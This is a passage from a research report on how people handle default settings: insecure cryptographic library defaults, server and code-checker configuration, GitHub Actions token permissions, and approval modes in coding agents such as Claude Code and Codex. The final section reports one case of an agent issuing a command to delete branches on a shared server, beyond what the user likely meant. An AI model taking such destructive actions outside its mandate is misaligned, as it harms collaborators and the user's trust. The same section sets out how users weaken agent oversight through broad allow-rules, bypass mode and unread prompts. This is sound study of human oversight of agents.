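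Differences between the studies may explain some of the gap between 88% and 52%. The Python projects were popular and public, and they were studied eight years later. The Python figure also includes potential misuses, many of which may be harmless. Still, Wickert and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on the design of the Python libraries. One library, PyNaCl, does not offer ECB. Another, called cryptography, steers programmers towards a ready-made recipe that sets the mode for them.

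Wickert and colleagues found 13 definite uses of ECB in these projects. The programmer had named the mode explicitly in all 13, so a better default would not have prevented any of them. By contrast, some of the Java apps that Egele and colleagues studied used ECB because the programmer had not specified a mode.

Only 7% of the 1,501 possible misuses were in a project's own code, and the rest were in packages that the project depended on. A programmer who installs such a package doesn't see the line that sets the mode unless they read the package's source code, and even then they would have to recognize the misuse.

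### The same tasks with five libraries

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment to test how the choice of library affects what programmers do, which surveys of existing code can't show. As *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* reports, they sent emails that didn't mention security to about 52,000 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of the 1,571 who agreed to take part, 256 finished and gave usable answers. About three quarters of the 256 programmed as part of their main job, and about three quarters had no background in IT security.

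Participants had good reason to care about security. They were to imagine writing an app for volunteers who collect evidence of pollution, child labour and human trafficking in dangerous places, where someone might confiscate and hack their devices.

Acar and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five libraries. Of those who finished, 149 worked on symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. They had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt text. The other 107 did similar tasks with asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, and also had to check whether a digital certificate was valid.

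The researchers judged whether each solution worked, and then whether the working solutions were secure. They counted a solution as insecure if it contained even one weak choice. The table compares the libraries on the symmetric tasks. The odds of a secure solution are the chance that it is secure divided by the chance that it is not.

| Library | Who chooses the settings for encryption | Odds of a secure solution, relative to PyCrypto | 95% confidence interval |
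|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | The programmer, but the mode is ECB if left out | 1 | – |
| M2Crypto | The programmer, who must name a cipher and mode | 2.2 | 0.7 to 7.1 |
| PyNaCl | Mostly the library | 11.3 | 4.5 to 28.6 |
| cryptography.io | The library, for simple tasks | 19.3 | 7.8 to 48.0 |
| Keyczar | The library | 24.5 | 6.3 to 95.4 |

Programmers did far better with the three libraries that chose the settings for them than with PyCrypto. M2Crypto required programmers to pick a cipher and mode, which resembles an active choice, and its results were not clearly better than PyCrypto's. Forcing people to choose helps only if they know what to choose or can find out.

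*Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which repeated part of the experiment, gives more detail on the original results for two of the libraries. Nearly everyone who had to encrypt text produced code that worked. All the working solutions written with cryptography.io were secure, but only 20% of those written with PyCrypto were. Storing a key was harder, and only 30% of working solutions were secure with cryptography.io and 5% with PyCrypto.

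The 80-point difference on the encryption task is larger than most default effects, but defaults didn't cause all of it. The libraries also differed in documentation, examples and ease of use. Difficulty could have distorted the results for Keyczar in particular. Its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure, and the people who got it to work may have been unusually skilled.

A comparison within cryptography.io gives better evidence that the settings mattered. The library has a simple layer that makes the choices for programmers and a second layer, called "hazmat" (short for hazardous materials), in which they make many of the choices themselves. The simple layer was enough for most of the symmetric work, but the asymmetric tasks mostly required hazmat. Programmers using cryptography.io had about 19 times the odds of producing a secure solution as those using PyCrypto on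 the symmetric tasks, but only about 1.5 times the odds on the asymmetric ones. The tasks also differed, so this is not a perfect test, but the library and its makers were the same.

### Copied code and false confidence

Some PyCrypto users got ECB by default because they didn't specify a mode, while others specified ECB themselves. Acar and colleagues do not report how many did each, so their experiment can't show how much damage the default alone did.

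Some other mistakes did not come from the default. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated cipher that programmers have to select by name. Nine of them mentioned blog posts or answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that contained insecure code. When the researchers searched Google for how to encrypt with PyCrypto, the first results used DES. The same search for M2Crypto returned examples that used AES, and no M2Crypto user chose an insecure cipher.

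A copied example works much like a default because the programmer starts with a finished answer, and changing it takes effort and some idea of what is wrong with it. Pasting in code also had an immediate benefit, roughly tripling the odds of a working solution. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but they have no equally easy way to check whether it is secure.

The documentation didn't always help. PyCrypto's documentation included an example that used AES in ECB mode and contained no warning about the default. Even good documentation did not guarantee security. The example in cryptography.io's documentation used a random salt, a value that makes stored passwords harder to guess, but did not explain why the salt should be random. Users of that library were more likely than others to replace the random salt with a fixed value.

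After the tasks, Acar and colleagues showed participants their own solutions and asked whether the solutions were secure. In 78 of 396 cases, about 20%, the participant believed that an insecure solution was secure, and so had no reason to look for a default to change.

Fulton and colleagues tested the two libraries again with 35 freelance programmers and students, who wrote code for the same symmetric tasks. They used the old versions of the libraries because newer versions have fixed many of the insecure defaults. Of the working solutions, 70% were secure with cryptography.io and 43% with PyCrypto. The gap was smaller than in the original study, but the odds of a secure solution were still 4.7 times as high with cryptography.io (1.4 to 19.4).

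### Does experience help?

In the study by Acar and colleagues, neither experience with Python nor previous use of the assigned library predicted whether a solution worked or was secure. But only 18 people had used their assigned library before, so the study provides little evidence about the value of practice with a particular library.

A background in security may have helped a little. It multiplied the odds of a secure solution by an estimated 1.57, with an interval from 0.94 to 2.61, so the effect could be zero or fairly large. The estimated effect of the library was much larger. Among PyCrypto users' working symmetric solutions, 15% were secure. Multiplying the odds by 1.57 would raise that share to about 22%, while multiplying them by 19.3, the estimate for switching to cryptography.io, would raise it to about 77%.

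This still doesn't show whether experts resist insecure defaults better than novices do. To find out, the researchers would have to test whether the choice of library made less difference for people with a security background. A cryptographer might write secure code with any of the five libraries, while a web developer might manage it only with the simple ones. In their published model, the researchers assumed that a security background improves the odds of writing secure code by the same factor whichever library people use. They also asked about background only as a yes-or-no question, and someone can work in IT security for years, managing passwords and firewalls, without learning much about encryption modes.

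Practice with cryptographic code does not seem to help much either. In *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019) collected 2,324 open-source projects that used Java's cryptographic API. They ran a misuse checker on the code and traced each relevant line to the last person who had changed it. Of the 9,160 lines, 5,897 (64%) were insecure. Among the developers, 440 had written only secure lines, 647 only insecure ones and 491 some of each.

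The researchers measured experience by how many of these lines a developer had written, how many parts of the API they had used, how many projects they had worked on and over how many days. Developers who had written more lines had more secure and more insecure ones, but the secure share was no higher. Those with nine or more lines did no better than those with five to eight.

Developers with only two to four lines differed significantly from the others. Hazhirpasand and colleagues attribute this to the small number of lines, since someone with two lines can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. That is reasonable, but excluding this group removes the developers closest to being novices. The study is therefore stronger evidence that moderately and very experienced developers perform alike than that beginners match them.

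*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of programming. A blindspot is something about an API that programmers tend to overlook or misunderstand. In Python 2, for example, the command `input` runs whatever a user types as code, so a malicious user can take control of the program. This behavior is as easy to overlook as a silent default, though it is not a setting that programmers can change.

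The researchers gave 129 Python developers puzzles made of short programs and asked what each program would do and whether it was safe. They compared the answers with an earlier study of 109 Java developers. Each person got six puzzles, four of which contained a blindspot. Python developers solved 74% of the puzzles without blindspots and 36% of those with them. Java developers solved 46% and 29%, respectively.

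Neither years of programming, technical proficiency nor skill in the language predicted how many blindspot puzzles a person solved. Brun and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and these strongly favoured no effect. However, Bayes factors depend on how large an effect researchers expect in advance, and the reported values are surprisingly extreme for about 125 people. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from experience.

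Two other features of the study limit what it shows about cryptography. The students had programmed for an average of 5.3 years, so few participants were true beginners, and cryptography was only one of the three kinds of API in the puzzles. In Python, blindspots reduced accuracy less in the cryptography puzzles than in the others. In Java, developers did about equally well on cryptography puzzles with and without blindspots.

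### Programming skill and knowledge of cryptography

These results make more sense if programming skill is separate from knowledge of cryptography. A good programmer can change `"AES"` to a safer setting in seconds, but has no reason to do so without knowing what a mode is and what is wrong with ECB.

Programming experience does not fill this gap by itself either. Programmers learn a great deal from crashes and wrong answers, which reveal their mistakes, but an insecure program runs just as well as a secure one. If an attacker reads the data, the programmer may never find out, or may have changed jobs by then. Each time a programmer uses ECB without trouble, the experience seems to confirm that it works.

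Experience and knowledge may have had such different effects across the studies in this report because they were not equally relevant to the choices people faced. The financially literate people in the experiments by Mrkva and colleagues had knowledge that bore directly on their choice, and defaults influenced them less. Most of the programmers had experience in a field related to cryptography. A proper test would require cryptographers, but none of the studies included enough of them to analyse separately.

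### Unseen, trusted or outside the specialty

A programmer might keep an insecure default because they never see it, trust whoever set it, or see it but don't know enough to judge it. These explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence for each is uneven.

The best evidence that programmers overlook insecure settings comes from the other two groups in the study by Fulton and colleagues. Instead of writing code, 37 people read code that already contained mistakes and explained what they would change, and another 40 had to find and fix the mistakes. One mistake was an insecure mode for encrypting a key. Only 11 of the 37 readers (30%) and 3 of the 40 fixers (8%) reported it. Both groups were looking for problems, which most programmers are not doing when they use a library.

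Fulton and colleagues blame the fixers' poor results partly on the tests that came with the code. Every fixer began by running the code, and 31 of the 40 moved on as soon as it ran successfully. The payment may have encouraged this, since participants could earn a $5 bonus for dealing with functional bugs but not for finding security flaws. Many employers probably create a similar incentive, because customers notice a missing feature more easily than a weak encryption mode.

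Brun and colleagues also found signs that programmers overlook the danger. Participants did not rate the puzzles with blindspots as harder, less clear or less familiar than the others. If they had seen the problem and struggled with it, they should have rated those puzzles differently.

The evidence for trust as an explanation is thinner. Brun and colleagues quote a developer from earlier research who said that people assume a command is fine to use because it is in the standard library. The same research found that some developers feel they have handed responsibility for security to the API. They are treating the library's choices as an endorsement, which would be sensible if the makers of standard libraries always chose secure settings. But programmers also copied insecure code from strangers' blogs, so trust in the library's makers can't be the whole explanation, and many programmers seem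 willing to trust any code that runs.

Lack of knowledge plays a part when programmers have to choose. Participants in the study by Acar and colleagues often picked keys that were too short when the library made them set the length. In the replication, two readers looked at the right line of code but complained that it lacked an initialization vector, failing to notice that it used ECB, an insecure mode that doesn't need one.

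There is also some evidence against this explanation. Acar and colleagues cite a study by Nadi and others of 100 popular Stack Overflow questions about Java cryptography, which found that most of the problems came from the complexity of the API rather than from a lack of knowledge about the subject. But people who post a question already know they have a problem. A programmer who gets ECB by default and sees the program work has no reason to ask, so this method would miss programmers who don't notice an insecure default.

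An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving programmers different amounts of information. One group could see only a message that the program is using ECB. A second could also learn that nobody recommends this default, and a third could also learn which mode to use instead. If the first message were enough, the main problem would be that programmers don't see the setting. If only the third worked, the main problem would be that they don't know what to do about it.

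### What happens when the library gives a warning

The closest existing experiment tested only the most detailed kind of message. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto to display a warning when someone ran code with a weak cipher or ECB. The warning included the risk, the line responsible, secure code to replace it, and instructions for turning the warning off.

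The 53 participants averaged almost 16 years of software development experience. They did symmetric cryptography tasks from the study by Acar and colleagues, some with the modified library and others with the original. The modified library showed a warning in 11 cases, and participants then made the code secure in 8 of them. With the original library, 22 cases would have triggered a warning, and participants made the code secure in only one. Across all the tasks, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the modified library and 26.9% with the original.

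That effect is large, although the numbers are small. We calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 94% for the 8 out of 11. Another five people dropped out after seeing a warning. If all of them had left their code insecure, the success rate would be about half, which is still far better than one in 22.

These developers had enough experience to change a cipher or mode easily, but only one in 22 did so without a warning. Most of those who saw the warning fixed their code, so few can have firmly preferred the insecure setting. In the switching model, the warning mainly raised the chance of noticing, but it also told people which option was better and made switching easier by supplying the code. Three of the eight successful solutions used the suggested code, and the other five used AES in CBC mode.

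The warning appeared in only half of the insecure cases in its group, because Gorski and colleagues had not written warnings for some mistakes, such as using a fixed initialization vector. Some of the warnings were about ciphers that the programmer had chosen explicitly, so the result is not purely about defaults.

A warning that appears each time the code runs also interrupts the programmer, who can stop it by fixing the code or switching the warning off. Of the three participants who left their code insecure, one tried to switch the warning off and two ignored it. The experiment covered only a first encounter with the warnings, and Gorski and colleagues planned a longer field study to see whether programmers would pay less attention as they grew used to them.

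## Do developers change the default settings of their own tools?

Many of the programmers in the cryptography studies didn't know that their library used an insecure setting by default. Developers do know that their servers, code checkers and automation services have settings, and changing one often takes only a line or two of text, but they leave most of them at the default. The settings they change tend to have visible effects, but people's needs may also differ most on those settings.

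### Hundreds of settings that few people touch

Server software such as a database can have several hundred settings. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, measured how many of them people change. Their main source was a commercial storage system, whose support service recorded the settings of many thousands of customers every week. They also collected configuration files that users of the MySQL database and the Apache web server had posted to online forums and mailing lists.

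| Software | Configurations | Settings studied | Settings that fewer than 1% of users changed | Settings that more than half of users changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | Many thousands | 412 | 54% | 6% |
| MySQL | 260 | 221 | 50% | 10% |
| Apache | 168 | 90 | 31% | 17% |

The storage figures are the most reliable because they cover every customer running one version of the software. Many people who posted MySQL and Apache files were asking for help with a problem, so their settings may be unusual.

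Most of these users are system administrators, who tend to have more technical skill than ordinary computer users. That is especially true of the storage system, whose buyers are mainly large organisations. It may be less true of MySQL and Apache. According to *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016), many people who now run open-source servers in the cloud have limited technical expertise.

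Some settings stay at their defaults because hardly anyone needs to change them. The developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, once made a value adjustable because they weren't sure what to set it to. Xu and colleagues searched the web and Hadoop's mailing lists and surveyed 15 Hadoop users, but found nobody who had changed it. They estimate that the storage system's maker could hide or remove 52% of the system's settings and affect fewer than 1% of customers.

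### When keeping a default causes trouble

Xu and colleagues also examined 620 configuration problems that users had reported. Depending on the software, 17% to 49% of the reports came from people who couldn't work out which setting to change or how to change it. Most of these people couldn't find the right setting. Once they knew which it was, the instructions were usually in the manual.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the figure for the storage system, 17%, is low because professional administrators have more experience. That is plausible, but the storage reports came from a company's support desk and the others came from public forums and mailing lists, and these sources may attract different questions.

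In other reports, a wrong setting had made the system crash, slow down or misbehave. Where these reports gave enough detail to judge, the user had wrongly kept a default in 94 of 207 cases for the storage system (45%), 24 of 45 for MySQL (53%), 12 of 40 for Hadoop (30%) and 7 of 40 for Apache (18%). In one Hadoop case, the default stored data in a temporary folder, and the user lost data when the machines restarted.

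Professional administrators keep some defaults they should change. But the figures are shares of reported errors, so they don't show how often this happens or whether less skilled people do it more often.

The defaults that almost everyone keeps seem to cause little of this trouble. Only three of the storage system's 94 cases involved a setting that fewer than 5% of customers had changed. In the other 91, the user had kept a default that at least 5% of customers had changed. This suggests that leaving a rarely changed setting alone is usually right, at least where a bad choice would cause a visible failure. A default that makes a database slightly slower or easier to attack may never prompt a support call.

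### Changing the rules of a code checker

A static analysis tool reads code without running it and warns about likely bugs or poor style. Each tool has a long list of rules, some on by default and others off. For *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (2016), Beller, Bholanath and colleagues collected 168,214 configuration files for nine such tools, mostly from open-source projects on GitHub.

For six of the tools, the share of configuration files that switched at least one rule on or off from the defaults ranged from 53% for Pylint, which checks Python code, to 95% for JSL, which checks JavaScript. But these files typically differed from the defaults by only one rule. More than 80% of all the files never changed after they were created.

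The figures also exclude every project that runs a tool without a configuration file, which is the simplest way to accept all the defaults. People often create a configuration file because they want to change something, which helps explain why most files contain a change. Some developers may also have copied their file from another project without considering each rule.

False alarms give developers a good reason to switch rules off. Beller and colleagues cite research in which developers needed three to eight minutes to decide whether a warning was real, and there could be as many as 50 false alarms for every accurate warning. A rule that keeps raising false alarms is an interrupting default. At three minutes each, 20 false alarms waste an hour, while switching the rule off takes a moment.

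But annoyance can't explain why developers switched rules on, because a rule that is off produces no warnings. More than half of the files for FindBugs, a Java tool, turned on two rules that were off by default, and more than half of those for JSHint, a JavaScript tool, turned on five. Either these developers read through the list of rules, or they copied a file from someone who had.

Beller and colleagues conclude that the defaults suit most projects. In five of the seven tools for which they report this figure, each default rule stayed on in at least three quarters of the files. Developers may agree with the rules, or they may not have examined them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the defaults didn't vary.

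### The access token in GitHub's automated workflows

One default on GitHub is easier to judge, because GitHub later called it too permissive. Developers use GitHub Actions to run workflows, which are sets of automated tasks such as testing the code whenever someone proposes a change. GitHub gives each job in a workflow a temporary token that lets it access the project and expires when the job ends.

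The token can have different permissions for different parts of the project. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes 16 kinds of permission, and the table lists four of them.

| Part of the project | With read access, a job can | With write access, a job can also |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | View the code | Change the code |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | View them | Open or merge them |
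| Packages | Download them | Publish or replace them |
| Deployments | View their history | Start or alter them |

A job that only tests code usually needs just read access, but the token originally had broad read and write access by default. The main exception was when someone proposed changes from their own copy of a project, in which case the token could only read.

Write access is risky because workflows run a lot of code written by other people. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* that 97% of the projects they studied used at least one ready-made component from a creator GitHub had not verified. Every component in a job can use that job's token. In a revised version of their paper, Moazen and colleagues describe attacks in 2026 in which malicious packages used write access to save stolen passwords and keys in the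 victims' own projects.

Developers have been able to restrict the token since April 2021. According to GitHub's notice of April 2021, they can list the permissions that a workflow needs, and the token loses any permission missing from the list. Two lines are enough for a workflow that only reads code:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
```

Administrators can also make read-only access the default for a project or a whole organisation. At the time, the token kept its broad access unless someone took one of these two steps.

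### How many developers restricted the token?

Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 projects. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, listed any permissions, and 62% of those limited the token to read-only access. Koishybayev and colleagues describe the other 99.8% as having more access than they need.

That description is too strong, because some workflows need to write, for example to publish a new release. A workflow file also doesn't show whether an administrator has restricted the token for the whole project. The researchers looked for projects where GitHub's automation had left a visible trace, so their sample probably favours workflows that write something.

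The researchers identified the projects from activity up to July 2021, only three months after GitHub introduced the list of permissions. Many developers may not have heard of it yet, so the 0.2% figure is weak evidence of what they would do with more time.

Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* provides a better measure of change over time because it compares two versions of the same 18,938 workflows. All came from active projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The share of workflows that listed no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

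These projects have enough users and history that many of their developers are probably experienced. Over 21 months in which GitHub promoted better security practices, the number of workflows without listed permissions fell by 1,844, or about one in nine. Some of the rest may have needed no change because an administrator had already restricted the token. But developers who listed permissions may not have chosen narrow ones.

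Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) also report, in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, that Java, Python and C++ projects often fall short of recommended practice on permissions. They suggest that platform defaults and the habits of each programming community shape workflows more than official advice does.

Moazen and colleagues judged 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular projects to have more access than they needed. Not all of this excess is due to developers keeping defaults, because GitHub lets them set permissions for a whole job but not for each step. If one step has to write, every other step in the job can write too.

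### GitHub changes the default

On 2 February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for workflows. According to its notice that month, the change applies only to new enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise, and new projects that belong to individuals. New organisations within an enterprise inherit the enterprise's setting, and new projects within an organisation inherit the organisation's. Existing enterprises, organisations and projects kept their settings. A company that joined GitHub in 2020 and never changed the setting would therefore still give workflows write access in a project it started in 2024.

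Four months later, in June 2023, GitHub acknowledged that many workflows still had full write access they didn't need because of default settings. GitHub released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions.

GitHub had been willing to disrupt existing projects in a narrower case. Its Dependabot service proposes updates to the outside code a project uses. In February 2021, GitHub announced that workflows triggered by Dependabot would get read-only tokens from 1 March, whatever the project's settings. It warned that any of these workflows that tried to write to the project would fail.

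When a token has too little access, the workflow stops with an error and the developer has to find the setting to get it running again, but when a token has too much, the workflow runs normally and the developer sees nothing wrong. In the switching model from the first section, the probability of noticing is therefore low under the broad default and close to one under the narrow default for anyone whose workflow needs more access than it allows.

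Suppose, with invented numbers, 100 developers each start a project, and 40 of the projects need write access. If the default grants write access, perhaps 6 of the 60 developers who don't need it notice the setting and restrict it, which leaves 94 projects with write access. If the default is read-only, the 40 developers who need write access see their workflows fail and turn it on, while the other 60 do nothing. The default changes the share of projects with write access by 54 percentage points, and the whole difference comes from projects that never needed it.

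The narrow default could work less well in practice, because a developer in a hurry might respond to an error by turning on write access for everything when the workflow needed only one permission.

### Why developers change some settings and not others

Users seem more likely to change settings whose effects they can see. Xu and colleagues had two people classify each server setting by whether it had an obvious external effect, such as turning on backups, or controlled something internal, such as the size of blocks in a memory cache. More users changed the settings with obvious effects. The researchers argue that people understand these settings better and can see what a change does.

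This is only a correlation, and visible settings differ from internal ones in other ways. Companies have different backup needs, so no single default can suit them all, while one cache size may work well for nearly everyone. Many of the settings that more than 90% of users changed hold information about the user's own system that the software's makers could hardly have known. People may therefore change visible settings because they need to, and might change internal ones just as readily if those defaults suited them as badly.

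There is less evidence that frequent use leads people to change defaults. Most of the configuration files that Beller and colleagues collected never changed, though they should have changed repeatedly if developers adjusted a tool each time it annoyed them. Of the changes developers did make, about a third came within a week of creating the file, but roughly half came after more than a month, so some people do adjust a tool after long use. The study didn't measure how often developers ran the tools. In a small accompanying survey, 64% of projects used them only sporadically, so many developers may not have seen enough warnings to bother changing the settings.

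Making a setting easy to find helps people who are already looking for it, as the support requests about servers show, but does much less for people who have no reason to look. MySQL's manual runs to 3,989 pages, whereas Abrokwah and Ghaleb found that a typical workflow file has only about 40 to 60 lines. Developers can restrict the token in that short file, but most of the workflows that Huang and Lin examined listed no permissions. Being easy to change helped little here, probably because nothing prompted developers to think about the token while their workflows ran without errors.

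None of these studies compares experts with novices, so they can't show whether skilled developers depend less on defaults. GitHub's change in 2023 could provide a test. GitHub could compare projects that individuals created just before and just after 2 February, and check how many had write access a year later. Grouping the developers by how many workflows they had written before would show whether the default had less effect on those with more practice. GitHub can see the administrators' settings, which outside researchers can't read from a workflow file.

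## How do software engineers set approvals on coding agents?

Unlike GitHub's access token, a coding agent that asks for approval interrupts its user constantly. Many developers respond by letting more of its actions run unreviewed, and heavy users of one popular agent do so about twice as often as new users. But those groups differ in how much they have used the tool, and none of the studies described here compares the approval settings of strong and weak programmers.

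### What an approval prompt asks

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the AI model behind the agent might read the code, edit a few lines, run the test and use the result to decide what to try next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, an instruction to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set off about ten such actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

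An approval prompt pauses the coding agent and shows the user its next action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that deletes a folder. The user can allow or refuse the action. In Claude Code, they can also select "don't ask again" to let similar commands run without a prompt.

Even a good programmer can't always tell whether to approve an agent's command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. An experienced programmer could read that command easily, but judging it also required knowing whether the user meant only the branches on their own machine and whether colleagues still needed the others.

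### The main approval settings

An approval setting determines which actions an agent may take without asking. By default, Claude Code asked before running commands or modifying files until August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The table compares Claude Code's settings with those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most of the Codex entries come from the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*.

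| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Prompts before commands and file changes | Read-only mode prompts before edits, commands and network access |
| Allow-rules | Saved rules let a class of commands run without a prompt | Saved rules let chosen commands run outside the sandbox |
| Sandboxed work | A built-in sandbox restricts what the agent's tools can reach | The agent works freely in the project folder and prompts before leaving it or using the network |
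| Automated review | "Auto mode" | "Auto-review" |
| Bypass mode | No prompts | No prompts and no sandbox |

In automated review, a model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user.

Allow-rules can be narrow or broad. A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter removes some tedious approval prompts and adds little risk. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. The rule therefore gives the agent almost as much freedom as permission to run every command, though a developer tired of approving Python scripts may not realize this.

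A sandbox limits what the agent can do, whether or not anyone is watching. Codex separates this setting from approval, so a user can turn off every prompt and still confine the agent to one folder with no network access. If Codex's sandbox doesn't work inside a container, which is itself an isolated environment, OpenAI describes running Codex there with full access. Someone who never sees a prompt may therefore be taking a large risk or very little.

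The two products also started with different defaults. In a folder under version control, which records every change and makes edits easy to undo, Codex recommended sandboxed work. Developers who accepted this saw no prompts for ordinary edits, while those who accepted Claude Code's old default saw one for each edit. The number of people who "keep the default" would therefore mean something different for each product.

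Switching is easy in either case. In Claude Code's command-line version, pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode. But developers don't always get to choose. Administrators can set the default for a whole organisation or forbid some modes. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An engineer there may use auto mode without ever having thought about it.

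### What changes as people use Claude Code more

Auto-approving means letting an agent's actions run without a person approving each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how often people auto-approved in interactive Claude Code sessions, by how many sessions they had already had. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this gradual increase as a sign of accumulating trust. Full auto-approve was still far from universal among the heaviest users. Many of their other sessions may have had some allow-rules, since the measure counts only sessions with no manual approval.

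More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic argues that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have spotted a danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

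Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate. Suppose all users, regardless of experience, have a 1% chance of interrupting at each action. They would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and nearly 10% of ten-action turns. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, they could have a higher interruption rate even if they don't watch the agent more closely.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This decline doesn't contradict the figures for customers, because it is measured per session. It suggests that how often people step in depends heavily on how well the agent is doing.

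### Could the curve rise if nobody changed?

The auto-approval curve compares users with different numbers of sessions, and those who reach 750 are unusual. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared on 18 February averaged about five a day, including weekends. The group with fewer than 50 sessions includes those same people when they were starting out, but also everyone who tried the product for a week and gave up.

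Dropout alone could produce the rise. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do, and nobody changes their setting. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% at sign-up to 40% at 750 sessions.

| | At the start | At 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Always auto-approve | 200 | 100 |
| Never auto-approve | 800 | 150 |
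| Share who auto-approve | 20% | 40% |

In this invented example, auto-approvers are about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. A gap that large is believable. People who dislike the prompts but don't change the setting may stop using the product, and people who auto-approve can run several sessions at once without having to click through prompts. Auto-approval would then partly cause heavy use. Anthropic's post doesn't discuss users who quit.

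People may also change what they use the agent for. A developer might approve every action on the company's product and none on a hobby project. If hobby projects grew from 20% of that developer's sessions to 40%, the share of auto-approved sessions would grow equally, even if the developer treated each kind of work the same as before. A shift to harder tasks could have a similar effect, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In a separate analysis of other companies' agents built on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

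People might also trust the agent more in later sessions because it has improved, even if practice has taught them nothing about when to trust it. A person's 750th session takes place months after their first, when they may have a better model and a better version of the product.

As Anthropic acknowledges, everyone began with manual approval as the default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to suit themselves. In terms of the switching model, some may have preferred auto-approval from the first day but taken a few weeks to turn it on.

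Anthropic could test the dropout explanation by checking how often people who reached 750 sessions had auto-approved in their first 50. If the rate was about 20%, their behavior changed. If it was already 40%, the curve mostly reflects who stayed.

At least some people become more or less careful about permissions over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, with a margin of error of about 9 points. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all so similar that "I stopped caring". Another had grown more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

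The survey result is harder to explain by dropout, because respondents were reporting a change in themselves. But that change was in how carefully they read prompts, which can decline while the approval setting stays the same. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have become careless.

### Allow-rules and bypass mode in 2026

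Anthropic's August announcement includes figures on what users had done with their settings.

| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
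| Plans that users rejected | 39% |

The first figure, from June 2026, was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule like the Python one. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or of users with a rule, in which case about a quarter of active users did.

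The other figures on settings are easy to misread. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, even for a harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so one developer who runs ten sessions a day counts as much as ten developers who run one each. It also can't be compared directly with the 20% and 40% in the February study, which concern sessions with full auto-approval at different stages of use.

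These numbers do show that many users had found a way to reduce the prompts. Gusto, another Anthropic customer, adopted automated review because engineers tired of prompts were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said that without blanket approval, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of a faster way to work.

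Some people keep the prompts but stop reading them. Anthropic suggests that the 97% approval rate reflects this, and an earlier Anthropic post gave a rate of 93%. But the approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because a careful user might also approve 97 out of 100 if 97 of the commands were harmless.

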